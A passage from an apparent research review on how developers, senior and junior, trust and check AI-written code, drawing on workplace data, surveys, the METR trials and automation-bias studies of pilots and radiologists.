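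| Measure | Before the mandate | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. They should have risen sharply if human review had collapsed and let through large amounts of bad code. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Reviewers also scrutinised AI code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for size, AI-authored ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to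 merging.

Still, much more code now gets through without human review. For every 100 pull requests at the company before the mandate, there were about 310 at the end, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. By the percentages in the table, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. If one of those 99 contains an error, no human reviewer misjudged it, because the company left the decision to the author and an AI tool.

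The revert rate could also stay steady while reviewers' judgement got worse. Suppose 10 per cent of changes were wrong at first and reviewers accepted 30 per cent of those. If better models cut the share of wrong changes to 5 per cent but reviewers began accepting 60 per cent of them, accepted errors would stay at 3 in every 100 changes. The study covers several generations of models, so this could have happened.

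He and colleagues counted how many pull requests were reverts but did not identify which earlier changes those reverts undid, so the measure does not show whether the company undid AI-authored changes more often than others. They also caution that a growing number of pull requests lowers the share that are reverts, that developers may use AI for safer changes, and that their measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on tools, so results may differ at other companies.

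They split the rise in output by seniority. AI adoption was associated with 27 per cent more pull requests for engineers on the lowest tier, 42 per cent more for senior engineers and 39 per cent more for staff engineers, the next tier up. The differences between tiers were not statistically significant. They did not split review outcomes by the reviewer's seniority, which would have been more relevant to whether experience protects against errors.

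### Acceptance by seniority

Junior developers seem more willing to use AI that completes code as they type. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers or teams earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code. At Microsoft, 81.6 per cent of developers with below-median tenure had tried it by the end of the study, compared with 72.1 per cent of those with longer tenure. These figures don't measure how many suggestions developers kept or whether those suggestions were right.

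At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10 per cent after its author adopted Copilot. Cui and colleagues treat this as a sign of quality, but it could also mean that Copilot's code looked better than it was. The share of successful builds (attempts to turn the source code into a working program) fell by about 17 per cent at Accenture and showed no clear change at Microsoft. Build results don't depend on anyone's opinion, but code with the "/safedir" fault could still build successfully.

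Acceptance of coding agents' edits appears to rise with experience. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied users of Cursor, a code editor that offers completions and an agent that makes larger changes on request. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) describes the results on the website of Cursor's maker, which has a commercial interest in them. Junior developers were more likely to accept completions, and senior developers were more likely to accept the agent's edits.

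*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that in the usage data from 86,665 developers, an additional 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6 per cent higher acceptance rate for agent edits. The association held after controlling for role, sector and seniority. The increase is relative to the average, so if less experienced developers accepted 60 per cent of edits, more experienced ones would accept about 64 per cent, not 66.

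Schulz suggests that experienced developers may use agents more skilfully, work on better-defined tasks, or feel more confident judging the code. That confidence may be justified, or it may lead them to check less. The invented figures below show how each possibility could produce the same rise in acceptance.

| Developer | Outputs that are correct | Accepts correct outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Overall acceptance | Wrong among those accepted |
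|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Experienced: better instructions or easier tasks | 67% | 80% | 30% | 64% | 16% |
| Experienced: better at recognising good code | 60% | 86% | 30% | 64% | 19% |
| Experienced: checks less | 60% | 80% | 39% | 64% | 25% |

Experienced developers would accept more AI output if they gave better instructions, chose more suitable tasks or checked less. The first two would lead to fewer errors, and the third to more. Only the third would support the idea that experience makes developers over-accept, and the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish it from the other two.

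Sarkar also found that developers with 6.6 more years of experience were 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan with the agent before asking it to write code, and that people who planned first accepted more of its edits. This fits the explanation that experienced developers give better instructions, but planning can account for only a little of the pattern. Even if planning doubled the chance that a developer accepted an edit, a 1.6-point increase in planning would raise overall acceptance by less than 2 per cent. Planning could still be a sign of other skills, such as describing a task precisely.

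The results for completions are some evidence against the idea that senior developers check AI output less in general. If they simply trusted AI more, they would probably accept more completions too. But they might still check agents' edits less closely because these edits are longer and take more time to read.

Designers accepted the agent's code 14 per cent more often than engineers did, probably not because they are better at evaluating it. They may have asked for simpler things, or judged the result by how the page looked. Some of the higher acceptance among experienced engineers could likewise have causes other than skill.

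The same study found that companies merged 39 per cent more pull requests after the agent became Cursor's default, with no significant change in reverts over the following six months. That comparison involved 24 organisations with access to the agent and eight without, and did not separate experienced developers from others. A better test would have experts judge a random sample of the edits each group accepted and rejected, without knowing who had made each decision.

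### Believed and measured speed

People often cite a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that experienced developers misjudge AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years completed 246 real tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with models that are now obsolete.

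Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI. At these rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developers would believe it had taken 80.

This is a large error by people who knew their projects well, but it concerns their speed, not the correctness of the code they accepted. A developer can lose track of time because she is checking every line, and then reject all the bad code. It is also possible to estimate the time perfectly and still merge the "/safedir" function. The trial also had no inexperienced group, so it cannot show whether experienced developers misjudge their speed more or less than others do.

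The slowdown has probably not lasted. In a February update, METR (2026) described a second experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For these ten, tasks with AI took an estimated 18 per cent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

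METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and lower pay probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI was expected to help most. Some participants also said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times being compared may be for code of different quality.

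## What experienced developers say about trust and checking

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how fast they had worked, so what developers say about their own habits may also be unreliable. But surveys reach far more people than experiments do, and they are the basis for a popular argument that experience protects developers from over-trusting AI. The argument is that senior developers say they distrust AI output, so they presumably check it.

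### Distrust in the Stack Overflow survey

The best-known figures come from Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which drew over 49,000 responses. *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (Stack Overflow, 2025) reports that 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46 per cent did not trust "the accuracy of the output from AI tools". Respondents were rating AI tools in general, not a particular answer or patch. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) adds that 33 per cent trusted the output and only 3 per cent trusted it highly.

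ShiftMag, an online magazine for developers, reports that 2.6 per cent of experienced developers highly trusted AI output and 20 per cent highly distrusted it. The Decoder, an AI news site, concludes that the divide grows with experience.

This is the strongest survey evidence that experience protects developers from over-trusting AI, but it is weaker than it sounds. The share of experienced developers who highly trust AI output is only about 0.4 percentage points below the share of all respondents. This understates the difference a little because the full group includes the experienced developers, but even if they made up half the sample, only 3.4 per cent of the other half would report high trust. The 20 per cent of experienced developers who highly distrust AI output are evidence for an effect of experience only if clearly fewer beginners feel the same. With so many responses, a gap of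 one point could be statistically reliable and still make no practical difference.

Stack Overflow is also surveying people about its competitors, since chatbots now answer many questions that programmers used to post on its site. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents are not a random sample of developers. Stack Overflow has since run a 2026 edition, and attitudes may have changed.

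Even a large gap in distrust would not show whether experienced developers over-trust wrong answers, because distrust alone doesn't help people tell wrong outputs from right ones. A developer's distrust also depends on the errors she has noticed. In the same survey, 66 per cent of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", so they had evidently caught those errors. Someone who merged the "/safedir" function and never learned of the fault would have no reason to trust the assistant less.

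### How people say they check

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, asked 162 people how they check AI code, but did not observe them doing it. The participants, recruited through a website for paid research, all practised *vibe coding*, which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. A third were non-developers, a third were novices and a third were professionals, who in this study included people with academic experience of writing or reviewing code.

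About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it. Novices most often answered "often", and only non-developers answered "never". The groups differed less on more detailed questions. The table shows each group's median answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
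| Tests or reviews it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts it without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes gives up debugging because the code is too hard to understand | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups differ significantly only on the last two rows, and both concern what people do after they have seen something go wrong. With plausible but wrong code, people often see nothing go wrong. The comparison between novices and professionals matters most for the equal-error claim, and those two groups did not differ significantly on any row. But with 54 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. One statement also combined testing with reviewing, so the answers can't show whether professionals read the code more and novices run it more.

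Of the 96 participants whose answers Fawzy and colleagues could match to a screening question four weeks earlier, 25 had put themselves in a different group. Such misclassification mixes the groups and tends to hide real differences between them.

When Fawzy and colleagues added people's weekly hours of coding without AI and two measures of AI use to a regression, the hours significantly predicted checking, but group membership no longer did. Each step up the six-step scale of hours raised the odds of more frequent checking by 15 per cent, so the odds would double from the bottom of the scale to the top. However, regular coding is a large part of being a professional, so adjusting for it removes some of the experience in question. The estimate for professionals was also imprecise. Their odds were 1.4 times those of non-developers, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.34. The result fits the idea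 that current practice matters more than a job title, but it doesn't show that experience is irrelevant.

### What developers said they had stopped doing

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them work. The developers had only one to five years of experience. The researchers grouped them by whether they had started work before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, or in 2024 or later.

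Among developers who started before 2022, a machine-learning engineer said AI had made him lazy. Security had become a lower priority, and he overlooked things and didn't read the code line by line. Another developer in that group said he did the same things he always had. A developer who started in 2022 or 2023 said, "I used to think through edge cases more." The newest developers had fewer habits from before AI to lose. One said he had not really worked without AI, and another said he usually just commits code if it runs and the tests pass.

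These are individual remarks, and Bappy and colleagues do not count how many people in each group had given something up. The grouping is also doubtful, because three of the six people in the group that started before 2022 reported only two or three years of experience, when they should have had nearly four by the time the study began.

After the interview, 14 participants did a programming task with Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. Although they had just spent about half an hour discussing security, all 14 left it out of their first request to the agent, according to the main account of the results (one passage says 12). Only two later caught a security problem that the task description had not pointed out.

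One of the two developers had asked for a web service that lets users update their profiles. She noticed that the agent's code took the user's ID number from the incoming request without checking it, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different number. The agent had arguably followed its instructions, because the task description specified that the request would contain the user's ID number. The other developer finished his task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. It mentioned attacks that overload a server, which he said he had not thought of.

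Bappy and colleagues conclude that the period in which people started work did not reliably predict who would catch problems. One of six people from the earliest period caught problems, as did one of four from the middle period and none of four from the latest. These groups are far too small to show whether the periods differ. The sessions are better evidence that early-career professionals often overlook security when they use an agent, but they don't yield a false acceptance rate because the researchers do not say how many of the outputs were insecure. One participant said that he was satisfied with his result for the study but would not have been at work.

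### Trusting code and checking it

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, 44 of whom had at least six years of experience. When asked how often they verified AI code before using it, 55.5 per cent answered "always" and 34.3 per cent "often", or 89.8 per cent together. Yet 44.5 per cent said they mostly or completely trusted AI code without modification, so at least 47 people, about a third of the sample, must have reported both regular verification and this level of trust.

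Those answers can be consistent, because some developers may trust the code after their checks rarely find anything wrong, while others may count a quick look as verification. The most common method was reading the code, which 78.1 per cent reported, while 46 per cent ran automated tests. In follow-up interviews with 20 of the respondents, 14 said they tested AI code, but only four said they examined edge cases. A developer could read the "/safedir" function, run it on two ordinary paths and truthfully say that she had verified it.

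Developers once expected to demand more evidence. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller and Gao, 2021) surveyed 103 practitioners about automatic repair tools in June 2021, before most developers had used an AI that writes code. It found that 72 per cent were willing to review generated patches, but the same share would look at no more than five before losing trust or interest. Extra test cases would increase trust for 93 per cent, and a report on how much of the code the tests had exercised would do so for 76 per cent. Either can mislead, since two ordinary tests exercise every line of the "/safedir" function and still miss its fault. Full trust would still require a person to review the patch.

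Their caution suited the tools of the time. Noller and Gao tried five of these tools on 60 bugs chosen from a standard collection, with a limit of one hour per bug. The best tool produced a correct patch among its first ten suggestions for only eight bugs, even though the researchers had given it the location of the fix.

The two surveys are not good evidence that standards fell, although 93 per cent wanted more tests in 2021 and only 46 per cent ran them in 2026. Respondents in 2021 were describing what would reassure them about tools that few of them used, while those in 2026 were describing their actual work, and 93.4 per cent of them used AI several times a day. The samples also came from different places. The older survey does suggest that developers hoped for evidence that required little effort from them. Although 69 per cent said they could supply additional test cases, 71 of the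 103 wanted little further interaction after giving the tool its initial input.

### Why people who distrust AI still accept its errors

Deadlines are part of the reason some AI code goes unreviewed. One respondent in Jahan and colleagues' study described putting AI code into a project without review because time was short. Another developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, had still not opened every file. Reading all of it in ten working days would mean reading more than 800 lines an hour, eight hours a day, which is too fast to read carefully, however little the developer trusts the AI.

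Even without a deadline, checking a patch may take a developer more time than it saves her. Suppose she expects 10 per cent of an assistant's patches to be wrong. A careful check takes 20 minutes and finds half of the faults, and each fault she misses will take up three hours of her time later. Checking then saves her an average of nine minutes per patch (0.1 × 0.5 × 180), less than half the time it takes. Even if she trusted the assistant less and expected 20 per cent of its patches to be wrong, checking would save her 18 minutes per patch, still less than the 20 minutes it takes.

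This developer accepts wrong patches without over-trusting the AI, because she knows how often it fails. If each missed fault lost the company 40 hours, her employer would still want her to check, because checking would save two hours per patch even at the lower error rate. A five-minute check that found the same faults would also be worth her own time at either level of distrust. For someone in her position, quicker checks would do more good than another warning about AI. The time checking takes is a common complaint, and in the Stack Overflow survey, 45.2 per cent of respondents said that debugging AI code takes more time.

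Developers may also check AI code less often or less thoroughly than they say. In a survey by Jahan and colleagues, 89.8 per cent of respondents said they regularly verified AI code themselves, but 63.5 per cent agreed that developers may rely on it without proper testing. The word "may" makes that statement easy to agree with, but the contrast would also be expected if people judge their own habits kindly. Only five respondents said they rarely or never verified AI code, but 14 ticked "rarely validate" when asked about their methods before production use, so at least nine gave a less flattering account in the second answer.

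There is some direct evidence that developers overstate how carefully they check. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, many participants said they had read the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not show it. Developers are also often overconfident about the result, and the security experiments found this even among those working without AI. This doesn't mean that most developers lie about checking. "Verify" can mean anything from one test run to an hour of close reading, and a survey answer doesn't show which.

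### Distrust can change what people delegate

Distrust could still protect experienced developers by changing which tasks they give to the AI. Suppose a developer has 80 routine tasks, on which the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 20 hard ones, on which it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If she delegates everything and accepts half of the wrong outputs, she accepts six errors. If she does the hard tasks herself, she accepts only two. Her false acceptance rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so an experiment that assigned her the tasks would miss the benefit. The benefit disappears if she leaves four errors of her own in the hard tasks.

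Some developers describe limiting what they let AI do. The machine-learning engineer who admitted to laziness told Bappy and colleagues that he would not use AI for debugging because he did not trust it with that task. Of the 20 people Jahan and colleagues interviewed, nine restricted which files or how much of the code the AI could change, and four delegated coding but kept control of business logic or major decisions.

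Distrust may eventually change how developers review code, as well as what they say. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in a sample of public projects, the share of merged pull requests from AI agents that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026, roughly the level for human-written ones. But for 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who reviewed the code was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5 per cent for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that AI code appears to get more independent review than human code only if that developer is counted as an independent reviewer, and otherwise appears to get less.

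None of these studies measured whether experienced developers choose tasks better than beginners do, or whether their choices reduce errors. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 33.3 per cent of professionals used vibe coding for production work, compared with 14.8 per cent of novices. Professionals naturally have more production work, but the difference still means that their mistakes are more likely to reach users.

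Choosing tasks well also requires knowing which ones are risky. The engineer who would not let AI debug his code picked setting up a new project instead, and said he would use AI for that "without any thought". Bappy and colleagues had included that task because it involves decisions about passwords, keys and default settings that are much harder to make secure later.

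## Faulty automated advice in aviation and medicine

Pilots and doctors worked with fallible automated advice long before developers did, and much of the research on automation bias concerns them.

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make a *commission error* when they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A developer who merges the "/safedir" function because an assistant suggested it makes a commission error. If a colleague wrote the same function, a reviewer who skipped the path check because an AI review tool raised no objection would make an omission error. The experiments on developers mostly measured commission errors, but omission errors will matter more as AI tools take over reviewing.

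### A mostly reliable aid

Skitka asked 80 undergraduates to operate a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

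| Average per participant | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped overall, leading to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 faulty ones. If people kept responding at these rates, the aid would stop being useful once roughly one event in five was faulty. A company can therefore be right to adopt a tool even if it makes staff miss some problems they would have caught without it.

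Participants followed too many of the aid's wrong instructions, although they did not over-trust it in the sense of overrating its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Yet they followed about two in three of the wrong ones, even though they had been told that the aid was fallible and had a correct gauge or map on the same screen. But they were students doing a course requirement, and the joystick took up much of their attention.

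### Experts and pilots

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation bias and *complacency*, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. They compared the experiments by the mental processes involved, and concluded that experts are affected as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove the effect. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Expertise can make the manual tasks easier, but even an expert can't look at two instruments at the same time.

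Their conclusion does not establish that experts and novices err equally, since experts could still be affected less. Practice with one system also differs from 20 years in a profession, during which someone might learn where that kind of system tends to fail.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens, in scenarios where they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

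Accountability itself may not explain that difference, since conscientious pilots probably both feel responsible and check more. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist who studies automation bias, nevertheless suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable could reduce the bias. The pilot experiment only weakly supports this, because its attempt to reduce the bias this way failed. It also had no novices for comparison, so it shows that professionals can make these errors but not whether experience reduces them.

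Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft tend to view automation more favourably, though the pattern is different for total flying time. Their favourable views could mean that they have become complacent, or simply that the systems work well.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison of experience levels. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

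| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These results support the frequent-error claim for radiologists and contradict the equal-error claim. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group rated more than half of the images wrongly, but they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Even if only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced and 11 were inexperienced, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between those groups would run from about 13 to 39 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain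 it.

The moderately experienced group did only five points better than the inexperienced one, a gap that could easily be chance. If experience protects only after a decade or more, a study comparing developers with two and six years of experience might find no difference. Years in radiology and software aren't equivalent, though, and a radiologist probably reads many more mammograms in a year than a typical developer checks file paths.

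Part of the experienced readers' advantage came from following the AI less. When it suggested too high a category, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. This difference concerns false alarms, which lead to unnecessary further tests. A suggestion that is too low may hide a cancer, which is more like an insecure patch that looks fine.

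The experiment doesn't settle the equal-harm claim, because nobody read the images without suggestions. Suppose a radiologist would rate 65 per cent of images correctly with no suggestions, 80 per cent with right ones and 45 per cent with wrong ones. The difference between right and wrong suggestions is 35 points, of which 20 are harm from the wrong ones and 15 are benefit from the right ones. Without a baseline for each group, we can't tell how much of the 36.8-point difference among the most experienced readers was harm.

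When the suggestion was right, the groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, so good advice hid most of the difference in skill. Across all 40 images, the very experienced group was about 10 points more accurate than the inexperienced group. If only 5 per cent of the suggestions had been wrong and people had responded in the same way, the gap would have been about 4 points. A company that compared senior and junior developers on all their AI-assisted work could miss a large difference in how they handle the AI's errors.

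Thirty per cent is also a high error rate for a medical tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated as well, and cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. In real use, readers might trust a proven product more, or lose trust in one that was wrong this often.

### Other doctors, and advice from language models

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

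Clinicians also accept wrong automated diagnoses in actual care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs. Researchers have rarely been able to measure how often developers accept wrong automated advice in real work.

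Trials with language models come closer to a developer's situation because the doctor reads a fluent answer in ordinary language. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains that the trial compared diagnoses by physicians who received erroneous recommendations with those by physicians who received error-free ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial of this kind, in which physicians showed significant automation bias.

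This design gives stronger evidence than a survey because participants are randomly assigned to receive the flawed advice. But, as in the mammogram experiment, the comparison doesn't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The physicians' training was about AI, not medicine, so the finding suggests that AI training doesn't fully protect people, but provides little evidence about the effect of clinical experience.

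A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, some of which were deliberately flawed. It tested whether a behavioural nudge could reduce automation bias. A planned analysis by physicians' level of experience could reveal a gap as large as the one among the radiologists, but with 72 people it could easily miss a modest one, especially if the nudge affected the groups differently.

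### Why experience might not help

According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, automation bias depends on how reliable a particular system has seemed in a person's past use, and people question the system less once they think it is right at least 70 per cent of the time. A senior developer who has used an assistant every day for a year has a lot of this experience with the tool. Dratsch and colleagues began their mammogram experiment with ten correct suggestions meant to build trust in the system, but they had no group that skipped them, so the experiment doesn't show how much they mattered.

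Rare errors are also harder to catch, even for someone who judges each output as well as before. Signal detection theory explains why. When nearly everything is correct, a faint suspicion is usually a false alarm, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything. With q again the share of correct outputs, let r be the cost of accepting a wrong output divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. The response bias that keeps the average cost lowest is

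- c = ln(r(1 − q) / q) / d′

For a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, which is quite good, this gives the following false acceptance rates.

| Correct outputs | If both mistakes cost the same | If accepting a wrong output costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 90% | 54% | 15% |
| 99% | 90% | 56% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row and chooses sensibly each time. As the AI improves, it makes fewer errors, but the reviewer stops a smaller share of them, so the number that get through can rise for a time. In the right-hand column, that number rises from just under 1 per 100 outputs to about 1.5, then falls to about 0.6. Reviewing assertions could also filter out fewer errors than the earlier base-rate calculation suggested, because that calculation kept acceptance rates fixed as errors became rarer.

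Someone who has used an assistant for years may have a more accurate idea of q than a beginner, and so may accept more of its errors without over-trusting it. Accepting them becomes a mistake if she underestimates the harm from a missed fault, which is easy to do with security flaws because the harm comes later and often falls on somebody else. Neither Dratsch and colleagues' study nor Skitka's button-pressing experiment varied how often the aid was wrong, so neither tested this explanation.

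The effort of checking gives experienced people another reason to skip it. According to the same review that reported more false agreement among juniors, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. An experienced person can often check faster, but may also have more work waiting. Being busy doesn't always lead to more errors, though. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both omission and commission errors, but neither task complexity nor interruptions affected either kind. They concluded that the errors depended on whether people checked the advice.

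### Why it might help

An experienced person may know where faults usually occur. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may notice that a suggested category doesn't fit the image, just as a developer who has fixed a path traversal flaw may question a check that only compares the beginning of a path. The mammogram results and the higher rate of false agreement among non-specialists both fit this explanation. But both come from comparing groups that differ in many ways, so neither isolates the effect of knowing about a particular fault.

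Experienced people may also form their own answer before the advice can influence them. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings, and PSQH cites research in which people who were confident in their own decisions showed less bias. Dratsch and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, which would require some radiologists to record a rating before they saw the suggestion. The database task in the experiment by Oh and colleagues showed that confidence alone is a poor safeguard.

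### Does this carry over to software?

Developers have better ways to check automated advice than most people who read scans. A radiologist must judge from the image, perhaps compare it with earlier ones, or order another examination, while a developer can run the code in seconds and try unusual inputs. If a patch crashes the program, even a developer who trusted it completely will find out. The mammogram figures therefore probably overstate how often experienced developers would accept code that visibly fails.

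People don't always use a good check when they have one. Skitka's participants could see gauges that were always right, yet most followed the automated aid when it contradicted the gauges. They had only seconds to respond while also tracking a target, whereas a developer can usually spend an hour on a patch. But a developer's tests are less dependable than those gauges, and passing tests can make her more confident in a wrong answer.

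Hidden faults may be harder to catch in a patch than in advice about a mammogram. A radiologist knows what kind of abnormality to look for and can see the whole image, while a developer reviewing a patch may have to think of an attack that nothing on the screen suggests. The radiologist may also learn from further tests on the patient that a rating was wrong, whereas the "/safedir" fault can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, perhaps after the reviewer has left the company. People learn most from experience when they find out about their mistakes, so experience should protect developers better against crashes and failed builds than against security flaws. None of the studies of pilots and doctors tests that prediction, and the radiologists' 26-point advantage can't be used to estimate that protection for either kind of fault.

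Skitka's aid gave short instructions and the mammogram system suggested a category, but a coding assistant built on a language model can also explain convincingly why its patch is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such fluent answers make automation bias more likely, though it found no study that tested this directly.
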